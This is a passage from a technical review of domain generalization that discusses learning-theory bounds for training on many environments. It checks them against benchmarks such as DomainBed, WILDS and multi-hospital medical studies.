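The guarantee depends much more on the variety of the training hospitals than on their number, N. A thousand copies of the same hospital rule out no more cutoffs than one copy does, while adding a single hospital with many borderline patients rules out most of the remaining cutoffs. In the last column, the new hospital follows a different diagnostic rule. The guarantee still holds, but it permits an error of at least 32% because every remaining cutoff is wrong for that hospital.

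The guarantee is empty when some surviving hypothesis is wrong about everyone at the new hospital, because it then allows an error of 100%, while tossing a coin would give 50%. This happens in the two-world argument if the class contains hypotheses that agree about adults and disagree about children. It is also likely when the class consists of neural networks flexible enough to be right at every training hospital and wrong everywhere else.

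A team can't calculate the guarantee without labels from the new hospital, but it could check how much the surviving hypotheses disagree on that hospital's unlabelled patients. If no two of them disagree on more than 5% of patients, f̂'s error is at most five percentage points above h*'s. This is only reassuring if h* does well at the new hospital, which Dwork and colleagues don't assume. Searching a large class for the pair that disagrees most may also be hard.

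For a class of VC dimension v, the total number of labels needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² × N(v + log(1/δ)).

Dwork and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound of this order. The lower bound uses a class in which every hypothesis except h* has error slightly above β at exactly one training hospital and α at the others. At the new hospital, h* is always right and every other hypothesis is wrong half the time, so the learner must identify h*, which requires testing hypotheses at all N hospitals. For N = 1,000, v = 70, α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.5 million labels, with constants set to 1.

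Multi-distribution learning can reach a fixed accuracy with on the order of v + N labels by combining several hypotheses, but this doesn't show how the combination will perform at a new hospital. If the class contains the majority vote of any group of its members, and β is more than twice α, then the combination is in H_β and on the order of v + N labels is enough.

Relaxing the benchmark set so that its members may fail at a fraction γ of the training hospitals removes the factor N from the number of labels. Without Q, however, we have no reason to expect the ignored hospitals to be unimportant. Suppose 99 hospitals have readings from 0 to 10 and one has readings from 4 to 6. With γ = 0.01, a cutoff of 4 returns to the set because it fails only at the one informative hospital, and the guarantee for readings from 3 to 7 rises from 5% back to 25%.

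A few labelled patients from the new hospital don't reduce the worst-case number of labels needed from the training hospitals. Dwork and colleagues show that the lower bound stands, up to constant factors, until the number of labelled patients from the new hospital is of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε².

With v = 70, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, a team needs about 7,300 patients from the new hospital, and with that many it could train on them alone. If every benchmark hypothesis has zero error at the new hospital, ε replaces ε² and the number falls to about 730. These figures are worst cases over hypothesis classes, and an easy class, such as one with two opposite diagnostic rules, needs far fewer patients.

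## What real collections of environments show

The theorems assume that the training and test environments are independent draws from Q, and most guarantee little without dozens or hundreds of environments. Few benchmark data sets for domain generalization meet both conditions.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 because earlier papers had compared methods using different networks, data and tuning rules. Two of its seven image collections, including ColoredMNIST, consist of altered handwritten digits. Of the other five, DomainNet has six environments and the rest have four each. In PACS, for example, the environments are art, cartoons, photos and sketches, and in TerraIncognita they are the locations of wildlife cameras. Each test holds out one environment and trains on the rest.

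Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and reported an average accuracy of 67.0% for pooling. The best of eight specialized methods reached 67.2%. This was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments. In 2022 Eastwood and colleagues reported averages for the five collections without digits: 63.3% for pooling, 64.6% for CORAL, 64.1% for quantile risk minimization and 61.6% for IRM.

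Nobody drew these environments at random, and it is hard to name a population of styles that art, cartoons, photos and sketches could have been sampled from. In the 2020 experiments, pooling was 88.1% accurate on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. If we treat the four styles as a random sample anyway, the standard deviation between them is about nine points, and the average has a standard error of 4.6 points. The published margin is 0.5 points because it covers only the variation between reruns on the same four styles with new random choices. Comparing two methods on the same styles cancels some of the variation between styles, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that a method would do better on a fifth style.

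The bounds give no useful guarantee here. With three training environments, the confidence term in the bound for pooling is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eastwood and colleagues don't compare quantiles on these collections because four or six environments are too few to do so.

In DomainBed, pooling averaged 63.8% accuracy when tuned by holding out whole training environments and 67.0% when tuned on held-out images from the training environments. This seems to contradict the theory, since holding out whole environments makes sense if environments come from Q. Most of the difference comes from ColoredMNIST, without which the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%. With three training environments, holding one out leaves only two for training and gives three scores for each setting, so this way of tuning may simply be too noisy.

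Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted whether these were the right data sets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets from real applications, some with far more environments. The last column of the table below gives the confidence term from the pooling bound at 95% confidence.

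| Data set | Training environments | Test environments | Rule for choosing the test environments | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | 243 camera sites | 48 | Random | 0.08 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (effects of molecules) | 44,930 molecular scaffolds | 43,793 | The smallest | 0.006 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads in photos) | 18 imaging sessions in Europe | 21 | Australia and North America | 0.29 |
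| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | 3 hospitals | 1 | The most visually distinctive | 0.71 |

Only iWildCam comes close to the two-stage model. Its 323 camera sites come from one conservation organization, so they aren't a random sample of all camera sites, but the random split makes the training and test sites interchangeable. Camelyon17 is furthest from the model. Pooling was 93.2% accurate on new images from the training hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital kept for validation and 70.3% at the test hospital. The last figure describes one unusual hospital and doesn't estimate the average risk under any Q.

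Koh and colleagues also kept only data sets on which pooling did much worse in the test environments. They left out several others with real differences between environments, such as reviews by different Yelp users, because accuracy hardly fell. WILDS therefore can't show how often new environments cause a large drop in accuracy.

The iWildCam results illustrate that a large number of records can still give an imprecise estimate of accuracy at new sites. Koh and colleagues drew 32 validation sites and 48 test sites at random from the same pool. Training on the pooled data gave 62.7% accuracy on the 14,961 validation photos and 71.6% on the 42,791 test photos. If the photos were independent, a difference of nine points would be about 20 standard errors. The difference arises partly because the share of photos with no animal in them varies between sites. Accuracy fell by 20 points from familiar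 sites to new ones on the validation data but by only four on the test data, so even 32 or 48 sites give only a rough estimate of the average.

Koh and colleagues compared pooling with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which is closely related to min-max ERM. The table includes RxRx1, a data set of cell images in which each environment is one batch of experiments. Higher scores are better.

| Data set and measure | Pooling | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
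|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, F1 score averaged over species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

These scores don't refute the theorem for min-max ERM, which limits the share of bad environments rather than the average score. The theorem's conditions also fail on OGB-MolPCBA. It requires an accurate error estimate in every training environment, which here is a scaffold, a group of molecules with a similar structure. For an accuracy of 0.1, with constants set to 1, that takes more than 1,300 labelled examples per scaffold even for a very simple hypothesis class. OGB-MolPCBA has plenty of training scaffolds, but they contain only 7.8 molecules on average. (Eastwood and colleagues give 3.6, which is the average for all 120,084 scaffolds.)

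IRM and CORAL didn't fit even the training data on the molecules. Their average precision on that data was 15.9 and 20.0, against 36.1 for pooling.

One WILDS data set does use a quantile as its measure. The task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, each reviewer is an environment, and the score is the accuracy that 90% of new reviewers meet or exceed. Pooling scored 53.8%, although its average accuracy was 71.9%, so its predictions were much less accurate than average for a tenth of reviewers. Group DRO (53.3%), CORAL (52.9%) and IRM (52.4%) all scored lower than pooling.

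### Quantiles on cameras and molecules

Eastwood and colleagues used iWildCam to test whether quantile risk minimization lowers the quantile it targets. The table gives the cross-entropy loss at the 48 test sites.

| Method | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.31 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| Quantile minimization, level 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
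| Quantile minimization, level 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile minimization, level 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training at level 0.9 gave the lowest 90th percentile, and training at level 0.99 gave the lowest 99th percentile, as intended. The pattern did not hold at lower levels. A network trained at level 0.25 had a worse 25th percentile than one trained on pooled data.

The estimated 99th percentile here depends on the one or two worst sites. With 48 independent draws, there is a 62% chance that none comes from the worst 1% of the population, so the fall from 4.99 to 3.44 is weak evidence about the true 99th percentile.

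Quantile minimization also had the lower average loss, which is odd because pooling is the method designed to minimize the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 sites may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test sites may not be draws from Q, because WILDS test environments tend to be harder. The second explanation doesn't fit iWildCam, where the split was random. The first is plausible because, judging by the spread of pooling's losses, its average has a standard error of almost 0.2. The quantile objective may also reduce overfitting to the training sites, which the theory of quantiles doesn't cover.

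The caveat about harder test environments does apply to the molecules. Every test scaffold contains exactly one molecule, so the scaffold's measured risk is the loss on that molecule. The reported quantiles are therefore taken over molecules, and they don't show whether a high loss comes from a difficult scaffold or an unlucky prediction. Quantile minimization at level 0.99 lowered the 99th percentile from 0.49 to 0.46 but raised the average from 0.051 to 0.053. It also lowered the worst loss, which comes from a single molecule among 43,793, from 16.04 to 7.16.

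### Has the pretrained model already seen the test environment?

Most recent methods start from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, including plenty of sketches and clip art. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that such data contained DomainBed's test environments.

They used a network of the CLIP type, which places images and captions in a common space. Before any further training, they measured how close each test image lay to a caption with its correct label. They then split the images of the five DomainBed collections into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned group, leaving out the lowest scores, where many labels were wrong, and the highest, where the image often contained the label as text. These are average accuracies:

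| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Pooling | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on all environments, including the test one | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Pooling no longer matches the best specialized methods. It does worse than the pretrained network with no further training, so fitting the training environments lost some useful information from pretraining. CLIPood avoids much of this loss by keeping the network's weights and outputs close to their pretrained values. CORAL scored 65.0% on all images, slightly below pooling.

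Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on what the network learned in pretraining. The comparison is partly circular, because the alignment score uses the correct label, and a well-aligned image is often one that the pretrained network already classifies correctly. Poorly aligned images are also harder for all the models, including the one trained on the test environment. But CLIPood trails that model by 6 points on well-aligned images and by 19 on poorly aligned ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop.

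An image's resemblance to a pretraining image predicted accuracy only weakly. It mattered more whether the network had learned to connect such images with the right words. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, CLIPood reached 58.5% accuracy at new sites, compared with 92.4% for the model trained on all sites. On PACS, the two models were nearly equal.

The bounds still hold for a pretrained network if its pretraining data is unrelated to the draw of environments, because pretraining then only fixes the hypothesis class in advance. But if that data includes images published by the training hospitals and none from the new hospital, the hospitals are no longer interchangeable, and the errors measured at the training hospitals may be too low. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues set up a separate leaderboard on which submissions must train from scratch.

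### Tests at many hospitals

Tests at new hospitals are still uncommon in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies tested a model on an independent data set. Most of those 40 trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of a tumour collection, rather than testing at new institutions.

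Where researchers do hold out many sites, the result can depend heavily on what they measure. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn, with 1,945 patients in total. The model ranked patients by risk about equally well at every centre, with a concordance index (the share of comparable pairs in the right order) between 0.904 and 0.968. But its predictions of the starting point of each patient's decline explained between 3% and 62% of the variance, depending on the centre, and this variation was unrelated to the centre's size.

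The good result covers eight centres with at least 20 patients each. Even if one finished model had passed at eight randomly drawn centres, the bad-environment rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. *A Dual-Stream Transformer with Self-Supervised Contrastive Training* held out each of 19 brain-scanning sites in turn to test a classifier for autism. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.93 at the best site and at least 0.70 at most sites, so the classifier would not meet a requirement that every site reach 0.70.

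Researchers sometimes also use the test hospital to choose the model. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) compares predicting antibiotic resistance with models trained on Stanford's data alone and with models trained on pooled data from four hospital systems. Its authors chose among the pooled variants partly by their performance at one of those systems, MGB, and acknowledge that the evaluation there isn't independent.

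*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) tests a way to model the dependence between patients at the same hospital, which ordinary regression on pooled records does not account for. A mixed-effects model gives each hospital its own random offset, so a shift shared by all its patients has less influence on the coefficients. At a new hospital, where the offset is unknown, the model predicts from the coefficients alone. The mixed-effects model reduced the mean squared error at new hospitals from 0.560 to 0.532, with a reduction in each of the ten repetitions.

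The gain is only 5%, but it required no data from the new hospitals. The study weighted hospitals equally, as the average risk does. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.223 at the training hospitals, less than half its error at the new ones. That gap isn't an estimate of the gap at a random hospital, because the researchers selected the new hospitals to be dissimilar.

### Varying the number of training environments

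The most direct way to check the theory is to add training environments and measure the error on new ones. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, the researchers trained on one, two, three and six environments from PACS, Office-Home and a collection of digits. The gap between test and training error generally shrank as they added environments, except when the test environment was photos in PACS or clip art in Office-Home. This is a weak test, since almost any theory predicts that more variety helps. The researchers also got to six environments by mixing the image statistics of pairs of existing ones, so the six weren't separate draws from a distribution.

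Synthetic data makes it possible to test more environments. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) used two interlocking crescents of points whose arrangement varies smoothly between environments. The test error fell below 10% with 20 training environments and stayed below 5% with more than 50. The error fell somewhat faster than 1/√N, which would reduce 10% only to about 6%. This faster learning is consistent with the bounds and unsurprising when a smooth rule connects the environments.

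*Agent-World* (2026) studies AI agents, and its "environments" are simulated worlds in which an agent uses tools. The average score on four established benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, with smaller gains after 500. The benchmarks were not drawn from the same population as the training environments.

Adding environments usually adds examples too, so it is unclear which of the two helped. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) tracks how well predicted risks match observed ones as the number of training hospitals grows from one to 32, but the amount of data grows as well. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) lists as an open question whether a greater variety of institutions helps independently of sample size.

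*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) separates the effect of the number of environments from that of the number of examples. It raises the number of training environments from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of examples fixed, with several random sets of environments for each number. The environments are rotated and coloured digits, and there is only one test environment, but the same design would work for hospitals. The number of hospitals could have a large effect. If 6.25% of the variance in a fixed predictor's loss lies between hospitals, 3,200 records from four hospitals estimate its average loss about as precisely as 63 independent records would, while 3,200 from 32 hospitals are equivalent to about 445.
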